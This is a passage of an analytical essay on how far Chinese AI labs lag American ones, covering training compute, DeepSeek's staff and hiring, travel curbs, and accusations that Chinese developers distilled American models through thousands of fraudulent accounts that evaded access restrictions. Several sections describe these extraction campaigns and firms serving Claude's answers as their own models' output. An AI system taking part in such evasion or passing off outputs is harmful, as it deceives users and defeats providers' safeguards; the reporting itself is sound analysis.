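|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 15 trillion | at least 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
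| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not on the model card | 9–21 × 10²⁴ if 15–33 trillion tokens |

The labs were open about scaling up. When DeepSeek released V3.2, it attributed the model's narrower knowledge to using less training compute than its American competitors, and said it would use more. It then trained V4 Pro with about three times as much compute as V3. Zhipu AI wrote on GLM-5's model card that scaling was "still one of the most important ways" to improve.

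Moonshot's efficiency figure for K3 helps to separate the two causes. The company said that K3's new architecture, data and training recipes together made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains as improvement for a given amount of compute. K3 also uses 3.2 times as many parameters per token. If Moonshot trained both models on the same number of tokens, K3 had eight times K2's effective compute, and slightly more than half of that gain (measured logarithmically) came from scale. If it trained K3 on more tokens, scale contributed more.

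K3 came out about a year after K2, so the 2.5-fold gain Moonshot reports is a little below the threefold annual improvement that forecasters commonly assume for the whole field. Moonshot's published methods are good work, but by that figure they did not make it improve faster than the rest of the field. Moonshot used the savings more to build a bigger model than to undercut its competitors. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price its model as a cheap substitute.

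Zhipu AI is something of an exception. GLM-5.2 was still about the size of GLM-5, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GLM (Zhipu AI)*, and GLM-5.4 is too. So the models' improvements since February 2026 must have come from further training, better data and methods, or copying.

Even after scaling up, DeepSeek did not keep pace with the frontier in training compute. Its compute grew threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4, while the frontier's would have grown 8.5-fold at the rate of about fivefold a year seen since 2020. If methods improved threefold a year on both sides, the compute formula implies that DeepSeek's lag should have grown by nearly five months, but the benchmarks show no such increase. Either the frontier's compute grew more slowly than usual in that period, as Anson Ho suspected, or something else helped DeepSeek, such as faster progress in methods, heavier reinforcement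 learning or distillation.

### What American labs keep secret

Nobody outside the leading American companies knows whether they already had these methods. The US chip analyst Brendan Burke told Mia Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that Chinese labs had cut the compute needed for attention about tenfold because they were short of compute, while US labs had at first used more compute on an inefficient technique. His claim about Chinese labs is in the published papers, but his claim about US labs is hard to check because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models. Google was selling a model with a million-token context in 2024, two years before V4, so it either had an efficient method by then or was willing to run an inefficient one.

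Leading US labs may already be using methods that are new to Chinese open-weight models. SemiAnalysis reported that this was the case for the 8-bit training used in DeepSeek's V3, and the same could be true of sparse attention or Muon.

Even the sizes of American models are mostly guesses. scaling01 cites a remark by the head of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, that the Opus and GPT models (probably Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4) were about as large as Cursor's own 1.5-trillion-parameter model. If the remark was right, K3 needed almost twice as many parameters as Opus 4.8 to reach a similar level on many tests. That would suggest American methods were better, though one can't tell from total size how many parameters a model uses per token or how long it trained.

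DeepSeek was behind Google in how much its model had to write before answering, which outsiders can measure. A special version of V3.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had nearly equal ratings on Codeforces programming problems, 2,701 and 2,708, but DeepSeek's model used 77,000 tokens per problem and Google's used 22,000. DeepSeek acknowledged the weakness. Its tokens may cost less to produce, so token counts alone don't fully compare the two models' efficiency, but Google could get similar results with far fewer tokens, which DeepSeek had not worked out how to do.

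Dean expected Chinese labs to be too far behind to discover anything that would help the Americans. Korean engineers and European academics have found uses for Chinese methods, and American developers can read the same papers for free. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could say whether they learned anything from those papers.

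## Who built DeepSeek's models, and why it published

DeepSeek's papers name the people who worked on its models. Most seem to have studied and worked only in China, and their publication records show almost no links to the leading US AI companies. If DeepSeek had relied on American secrets, one might expect to find former employees of American labs among the authors.

### The authors of five papers

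In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the 223 people who wrote five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and January 2025, including those on V2, V3 and R1. Zegart is a fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford. The study used OpenAlex, a free catalog with profiles of researchers that list their publications, citations and the institutions named on their papers. Of the 223, 211 had profiles and 201 had known affiliations.

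Of those 201 people, 111 (55%) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had been at a US institution at some point, and the other 41 had links to other foreign countries. Thirty-one of the 49 spent one year in the US, nine spent two to four years, and nine spent five years or more.

The study lists 65 US institutions. Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear. This is evidence against DeepSeek having got its methods by hiring people from frontier American labs. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAlex would have no record of someone who worked at OpenAI without publishing anything.

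Zegart and Johnston also used citation counts to dispute the common view that DeepSeek's researchers were inexperienced. The 31 people who worked on all five papers, whom they call the Key Team, had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1. But this compares DeepSeek's most regular contributors with everyone credited on o1. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's.

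In June 2026, the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five years or more in the US | 9 | 13 |
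| Median citations | 249 | 681 |

Other researchers had been citing DeepSeek's 2025 papers heavily, so the rise in citations doesn't show that the company had hired more experienced people. Most of the 13 people with long US careers had gone back to China. The Hoover Institution found that how long someone stayed in the US did not predict whether they returned.

### Mistaken identities

OpenAlex sometimes combines several people with the same name into one profile. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested OpenAlex on 900 researchers from each of China, the US and Europe. They judged its precision "not high", meaning profiles included other people's papers. One profile, for a Zhiguo Zhang, probably covered three people. This problem especially affects Chinese researchers, because many different Chinese names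 are spelled the same in Latin letters.

Some listed affiliations are also wrong. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes how the catalog's staff corrected 6,191 mistaken links between researchers and organizations on security watch lists.

Some careers in the Hoover study look like errors of these kinds:

- Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, appears as someone who moved back and forth between China and the US. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a 2024 interview, describes Liang's background as entirely local.
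- Guo Daya, a lead researcher on R1, appears with links to Microsoft Research in the UK and a university in New York State. According to Tech Buzz China (2026), Guo did a PhD at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, jointly supervised by Microsoft Research Asia. That lab is in Beijing, and OpenAlex may have confused it with the British one.
- Wang Bingxuan appears as a researcher who went to the US and stayed. 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*, reports that Wang left DeepSeek for Tencent at the end of 2025.

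The list of US institutions also includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer center in Houston, which are unlikely employers of people who build language models.

Mistakes like these give people foreign affiliations they never had, so the true share with purely Chinese careers may be higher than 55%. The opposite error is also possible, because someone who took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there would seem never to have left China.

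Author lists don't show who had which idea, and about a quarter of V3's 197 authors labeled data or worked on business and compliance. DeepSeek left 53 contributors off the author list of its first paper, though it credited 40 of them on later papers. The Decoder put the company's staff at about 130 in March 2025, far fewer than the number of authors, so the lists probably include interns, former employees and people on loan from High-Flyer.

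The study is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek relied mostly on people trained in China, but much weaker evidence about what the others learned in the US.

### Liang's account of hiring

In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the journalist 于 (2023) asked Liang whether DeepSeek would recruit from labs such as OpenAI. Liang said experienced people were the right choice for short-term goals, but ability, creativity and enthusiasm mattered more in the long run, and China had plenty of people with those qualities. New graduates and people one or two years out of university held most of High-Flyer's core technical jobs.

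In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from overseas and that "they are all local". Most were new graduates of top universities, PhD students near the end of their studies, or people who had graduated a few years earlier. But in the Hoover study, a quarter of DeepSeek's authors had been at US institutions. Mistaken identities probably explain part of the difference. Liang may also have been thinking only of the main researchers, or exaggerating a little to encourage Chinese engineers, whose lack of confidence was a theme of the interview.

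Liang's best example was latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts. A young researcher had studied how attention mechanisms were developing and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team to develop it. Anyone at the company could use the training chips without asking for approval, and management assigned more people and chips to ideas that showed promise.

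DeepSeek aimed to do original research. Liang told 于 in 2023 that DeepSeek would replicate GPT-4 and study its mysteries at the same time. He said copying would be cheap, because a lab could work from public papers and code and succeed in a few attempts, while research would cost more because it takes many experiments and comparisons. A year later, he said that people often put China one or two years behind the US, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation".

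Liang also roughly estimated that the best Chinese labs might need twice the compute for the same results because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this fourfold deficit in methods means a lag of about six months, even with equal chips. Adding a tenfold shortage of chips makes the lag about 16 months, close to the 14-month peak that Epoch AI measured in May 2024.

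In mid-2024 Liang, the head of China's most inventive lab, partly agreed with Aschenbrenner that China lacked know-how, but they disagreed about whether Chinese researchers could acquire it without stealing it. V3 came out five months after the interview and was probably about as efficient as American models of the time. Either DeepSeek had closed most of the gap in methods by then, or Liang had overestimated the gap.

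### Reasons to publish

Liang had planned to publish from the beginning, telling 于 that DeepSeek could share most of its results so that even small developers could afford to use large models. By 2024 he also doubted that secrecy would protect a company for long, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team's ability to innovate, which competitors could not copy. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing, and doing so helped it attract researchers, who like to see others build on their work.

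DeepSeek could afford to give its models away because High-Flyer was paying for the research and Liang hoped that other companies would build products on the models. Liang said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Publishing the methods lets other people test them. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, used V2's training setup for his own models, according to ChinaTalk. Zhipu AI later adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention and reported its own measurements. A company that had only copied other models could release their weights under its own name, but it would struggle to write papers describing new methods that work for other people. DeepSeek must therefore have understood its methods well, and at least some of them were new to the public literature.

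But neither the papers nor the open weights can show where every idea came from. A lab can invent a better form of attention and still train its model on an American competitor's outputs.

Researchers educated in China can still draw on Western research. Guo did part of a PhD with an American company's lab and contributed there to CodeBERT, a model of programming languages. Liang pointed out in 2023 that all large language models were built on published papers and code. DeepSeek's researchers could read everything that Google, Meta and American universities made public without leaving China.

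### Founders with American experience

DeepSeek relies less on people who studied or worked abroad than some of its Chinese competitors do. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took a first degree at Tsinghua University and a PhD at Carnegie Mellon. While at Carnegie Mellon, Yang co-developed Transformer-XL, an early method for handling long texts, with researchers at Google. Zhou Jingren, who oversees Alibaba's Qwen models, has a PhD from Columbia and worked at Microsoft for years, but Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead until March 2026, studied at Peking University. Zhipu AI grew out of a research group at Tsinghua, where its chief executive, Zhang Peng, and founding scientist, Tang Jie, took their doctorates.

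Moonshot and Zhipu AI have produced models of similar quality, so American experience doesn't seem to be necessary for a leading Chinese lab, though it could still save time. Some larger Chinese companies have hired from leading American labs. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead ByteDance's model research in 2025, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. Hires like these transfer American methods more directly than a year at a university does.

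In *The returnees*, Liu (2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers moving back to China. Any who worked at companies that no longer publish their research may know methods that Chinese labs can't read about.

### Restrictions on travel

In March 2025, The Decoder reported that DeepSeek was restricting its employees' travel. It was not clear how many people this affected, or whether the company or the government had ordered it. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, other companies later asked their top engineers to hand over their passports, on the grounds that they might know state or commercial secrets.

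By September 2026, some executives' spouses and children also needed permission for short trips abroad. According to 黃's summary of a Bloomberg report, *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), this was not a general ban and might not apply to every restricted employee's family. New rules that took effect on September 15 let the authorities stop citizens who have broken export control or technology trade rules from leaving the country, if the violation could endanger China's industrial or technological security.

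These restrictions affect knowledge that people don't write down, such as which experiments failed or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong, but they don't stop anyone from reading a paper or downloading a model. A researcher quoted in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) called the unwritten knowledge "the tacit layer" and expected it to stop moving as students and mid-career engineers found it harder to cross borders.

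The AI Futures Project's forecast relies on methods leaking both ways between the US and China, and travel restrictions reduce the leakage through hiring. They make it harder for American companies to recruit Chinese researchers, but they may also discourage Chinese researchers in the US from going home, since they might not be able to leave again. The restrictions could therefore lengthen or shorten the lag. American labs publish less than Chinese ones, so China probably loses more knowledge than the US does when personal contact declines.

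### Departures within China

Researchers have continued to move between Chinese companies. 冯 lists four who left DeepSeek between November 2025 and April 2026: Luo Fuli for Xiaomi, Wang for Tencent, Ruan Chong for the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai, and Guo for ByteDance. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a Chinese report that Guo's pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options.

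According to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*, ten of V4's nearly 300 contributors, or about 3%, are former employees. But all four people 冯 names belonged to the 31-person Key Team, which therefore lost at least 13% of its members in six months. The Hoover follow-up reports that the Key Team stayed at 31, but only because DeepSeek still credits people who have left.

The departures reportedly helped persuade Liang to take outside investment, which in 2024 he had not planned to do. GMT8 Press' *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* reports that the company made investors agree not to poach its staff. Employees received stock options, and 冯 reports that news of departures became rare after the first funding round. DeepSeek also began to look for experienced staff. Tao's (2026) *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems,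 applications* reports that it advertised about 150 jobs in September for engineers with two to ten years' experience. None were research jobs, so the company may still prefer recent graduates for research.

Other companies lost more people. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

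These moves have part of the effect on the lag that the national project has in *AI 2027*. They bring DeepSeek's unwritten knowledge to companies with more chips, such as ByteDance, although they don't pool the chips themselves. GMT8 Press notes that Xiaomi's models have beaten DeepSeek's on several benchmarks since Luo joined. Luo's experience may have helped, although Xiaomi could also have used DeepSeek's papers. American labs learn little from these moves because the people stay in China.

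### Closed Chinese models

Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Alibaba offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, its largest models of 2025, only as online services, but published the weights of smaller models. ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, was also closed.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep their weights private, because other businesses can run a published model and sell access to it without paying for the training. Liang promised in 2024 that DeepSeek would not become closed, and it published V4's weights in 2026. But DeepSeek now has outside investors, and in 2023 Liang had complained that venture capitalists wanted quick commercial returns.

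The government has not forced companies to close their models. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites state media as saying that both companies could continue to take their models abroad. The exemption may encourage companies to publish, since a published method would escape the controls.

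If more Chinese labs stop publishing, the argument in *Why America Wins* weakens, because American companies can easily copy a discovery from a paper but not from a closed model. Other Chinese labs would also lose access to those discoveries, though they could still hire the people who made them. A company can close its weights and still publish its methods, so the number of closed models alone would not show how much knowledge labs had stopped sharing.

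## Evidence of distillation and theft

By September 2026, US companies and agencies had accused most of the leading Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones, and Anthropic had attributed about 190 million exchanges with Claude to five of these developers. The evidence that distillation happened is strong, but the evidence of how much the Chinese models gained from it is much weaker. The accusation of stealing secret methods or weights is separate and needs different evidence.

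### The February accusations

OpenAI had suspected since January 2025 that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. Mahmood (2026) said in written testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that OpenAI had sent the committee a letter on February 12, 2026, and that Google, Anthropic and xAI had made similar accusations.

The News quotes two of the letter's main claims, that OpenAI had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" trying to get around its access restrictions, and that it knew employees had written code to collect outputs from US models for distillation. Both claims are about conduct, and neither quotation gives a number of exchanges or names a model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs. OpenAI went further and drew a conclusion about what DeepSeek gained when it described "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, a phrase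 that Taipei Times (2026) quotes from Bloomberg's report. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

OpenAI also accused other Chinese developers and university labs of using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). This charge is weaker than the one against DeepSeek, because such use doesn't prove that anyone built a competitor.

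Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests were for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
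| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Anthropic could observe the requests, their timing and the account records. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The case against MiniMax is the most detailed because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The speed, the volume and the narrow range of tasks fit data collection much better than ordinary use, though an ordinary customer might also switch to a better model.

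These records can't by themselves support Anthropic's conclusion that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that people had wrongly taken this progress as evidence that export controls don't work. Testing that conclusion would require comparing the Chinese models with versions trained without Claude's outputs. Anthropic sells a competing product and supports export controls, so it had reasons to prefer this explanation. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report.

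### The charges grow

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China and other foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation. He argued that distilled products could seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If he was right, public benchmarks would understate how far Chinese models lag.

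Anthropic's counts also rose. In a June letter to two senators, it said that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had collected about 28 million Claude responses between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May through July at more than 151 million. If the first count was complete, at least 123 million of those came after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 0.6 million a day in the period covered by the letter. Either the traffic more than tripled, or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

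The September report covers seven companies and gives totals for five. The periods differ, so the daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
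| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

Not every exchange with Claude produced a new training example. Zhipu AI used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and also had Claude judge answers and filter training data. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training software and study model architectures, which is closer to using it as an engineer than to distillation. Alibaba was apparently getting some of the research help that American labs get from their own models.

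Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Anthropic reports that both companies collected such exchanges for training. This also makes the lag harder to measure, because a person testing Kimi through Moonshot's own service could have been scoring Claude. Testers can avoid this by running the published weights themselves.

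### The agencies' list

The US government made its most sweeping accusation on September 8, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and StepFun, a Shanghai developer, have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

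The agencies based that last judgment on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies thought the outputs were worth a lot of trouble, but not how good their models would have been without them.

Some details are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. Eight of the 12, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1, so they can't have contributed to the original R1 or V3. Some came out even after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.1 and V3.2, in which case the list is evidence about DeepSeek's later models rather than the original R1 and V3.

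The agencies make a more specific charge against Moonshot, that it used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. GPT-4o data can't have brought K2 to the frontier, because DeepSeek's V3 had already outperformed GPT-4o half a year before K2 came out. GPT-4o could still have been useful for cleaning or rewriting data.

The claim about K3 is more serious, but Moonshot had little time to train it on Fable 5's outputs. Anthropic released Fable 5 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and restrictions on Fable 5 began three days after the release. V3, a much smaller model, took 57 days to train. Most of K3's training must therefore have happened before Fable 5 was available, though Fable 5's outputs could have shaped the last stages, when a model learns to follow instructions and work as an agent. In its account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic names Opus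 as the main target and doesn't mention Fable 5. The agencies may have had other evidence.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The article also notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. In private, Chinese officials seem to have disputed whether distillation is wrong more than whether it happens. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned them that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but promised nothing concrete.

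### What Chinese researchers wrote themselves

The account of the Chengdu meeting comes from *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This evidence doesn't depend on American companies' account records, because the researchers describe the work themselves.

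In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on answers from OpenAI's o1. The team selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

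Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process in April 2025. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then training a smaller model to do the same.

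A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because an American model only has to answer a difficult question once, and the Chinese team can then use the answer in training as often as it likes. This lets a company short of chips buy the results of someone else's computing.

These documents show that distillation was widespread and often done quite openly. They are less useful for explaining the lag at the frontier, because the three projects targeted fairly narrow skills and two of them trained small models. Reuters was also looking for distillation, so the number of documents doesn't show what share of Chinese research depends on it. In government documents, officials encouraged companies to use distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not tell them to distill American models.

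### How much text the exchanges contain

Nathan Lambert, who helped to build the open model Olmo 3, tried to put Anthropic's February figures in proportion in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He guessed that an exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax together had 16.4 million exchanges, so

16.4 million × 10,000 to 25,000 ≈ 160 to 410 billion tokens

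Lambert rounded this to 150–400 billion tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning used about 20 billion tokens of data that a team could have made this way, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. The two companies had therefore collected enough to substantially improve the later stages of training.

By the same rule, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, or at most about 0.01% of V4's 33 trillion training tokens. The number of exchanges is modest even for fine-tuning, since DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for R1. Lambert expected the effect on V4 to be negligible and suspected that a small team had done the work without most of the company knowing.

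In 14 days in July, Anthropic counted 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek as in its whole February report. DeepSeek had already released V4 in April, so this data can't explain V4's performance, but it could have helped V4.1 Flash, which came out in September.

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, a large amount even compared with the training text of a whole model. This probably overestimates the new material, because an agent usually resends the earlier conversation with every request. If each exchange added only 1,000 new tokens, the total would be about 150 billion, still more than seven times Olmo 3's 20 billion.

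These counts cover only the Claude traffic that Anthropic detected. A company with a low count might have been using GPT or Gemini heavily. Lambert thought the February counts represented a small fraction of the training data that developers generate with US companies' models, much of it for legitimate purposes.

### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation originally had a more exact meaning. In the form Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word. If the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the student learns all three numbers. A customer of a paid service usually sees only the word the model chose, so, as Lambert points out, Chinese companies can't do the original kind of distillation with closed American models. They have to learn from finished text, which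 carries less information per word.

The most useful text for distillation is the teacher model's reasoning. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports Anthropic's finding that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning solved 71.8%.

That difference can be converted into a rough lag. The first student's odds of solving a problem were 4.1 to 1 and the second's were 2.5 to 1, so full reasoning made the odds about 1.6 times as high. On the scale that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4, where 200 points triple the odds, this equals about 87 points. The frontier was then gaining more than 50 points a month, so access to the full reasoning was worth about a month and a half. This estimate depends on one student model and one benchmark. It also leaves out whatever the student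 gained from the summaries and final answers, because the source gives no score for the same model without any distillation.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in coding and defensive security work. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, reports that student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries and stayed ahead after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Both companies were explaining why they hide their models' reasoning, so they had an interest in showing that it matters. DeepSeek had no such interest when it found that a 32-billion-parameter model learned far more from R1's reasoning than from reinforcement learning applied to it directly.

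Anthropic reports that a student model can acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. In its experiments, distillation produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. If so, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to the benefit, and the first few hundred thousand may help much more than the next hundred million.

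Lambert gives reasons to expect less from distillation. Training on a particular teacher model's outputs sometimes makes a student model worse, and researchers can't easily predict when, so a lab has to experiment to get any benefit. The best models also depend increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's text can't replace them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, likewise says a student's ability depends partly on how much compute its developer has for training.

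A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing the problems and grading the answers. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs used Claude for both. The student model still has to make its own attempts, so this reduces the need for staff time and data more than the need for chips.

### The main reason or one of several

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert did not think distillation was crucial even to the later stages of training, and he doubted that anyone could easily measure in months how much it affects the lag.

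DeepSeek's own researchers gave the most direct estimate. If losing distillation would stretch their lag to nine months from three to six, as they feared, it was worth three to six months. In the compute formula, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the equivalent increase in efficiency is

15^(3/12) ≈ 2 to 15^(6/12) ≈ 4

By this estimate, distilling American models helped DeepSeek about as much as two to four times its actual compute would have. Epoch AI similarly guesses that distillation narrows the gap "several times". Neither figure comes from an experiment, and the DeepSeek researchers were imagining a worst case.

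If DeepSeek had a tenfold shortage of compute, the formula alone would put it ten months behind the frontier. Distillation could then close roughly a third to a little over half of that gap. This would make it very important, and perhaps the largest single cause of the short lag in some periods. But other factors, such as better methods and heavy investment in reinforcement learning, would still be needed to explain why a lab with so few chips was only months behind.

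Distillation's importance has probably changed over time. It does little to explain why V3 was so cheap to run, because a model does the same amount of arithmetic per token whatever text it learned from. If efficiency means performance for a given budget, Just Security is right that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", since distilled data can improve a model's answers at little cost. By 2026, American models had become much better at long agent tasks, and Claude's outputs were unusually useful for training other models to do them. Lambert expected Claude's advantage to fade within months as other models caught up.

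American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers now collect around 90 to 99 percent less data from Claude. If distillation is the core of Chinese development, as the US agencies claim, Chinese progress should slow sharply unless Chinese companies find other models to distill, such as weaker American models or each other's open-weight ones.

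### Stolen methods

Distillation lets a lab train on text generated by another model, but it doesn't reveal that model's architecture, its training data or the experiments that failed. It is therefore poor evidence for the prediction in *Situational Awareness* that China would steal American methods. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also distinguishes distillation from theft, listing industrial espionage alongside distillation and efforts to get more chips.

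The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets is the case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Ding with copying more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together in a data center. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026.

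A country short of good chips would want this kind of knowledge, and the case shows that one employee can take a great deal of it. But the two companies were small and didn't build any of the leading Chinese models. The files covered how to run a computing cluster, not how to train a reasoning model. The case makes further thefts more believable, but it doesn't explain anything about DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

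The Ding case also shows how long a company may take to notice that its files are being copied. According to the indictment, Ding began copying files in May 2022, and Google did not start asking questions until December 2023.

### Stolen weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and the three US agencies accused Chinese companies of collecting model outputs, not of copying weights. Weight theft would be a much more serious charge, and the one most relevant to *AI 2027*.

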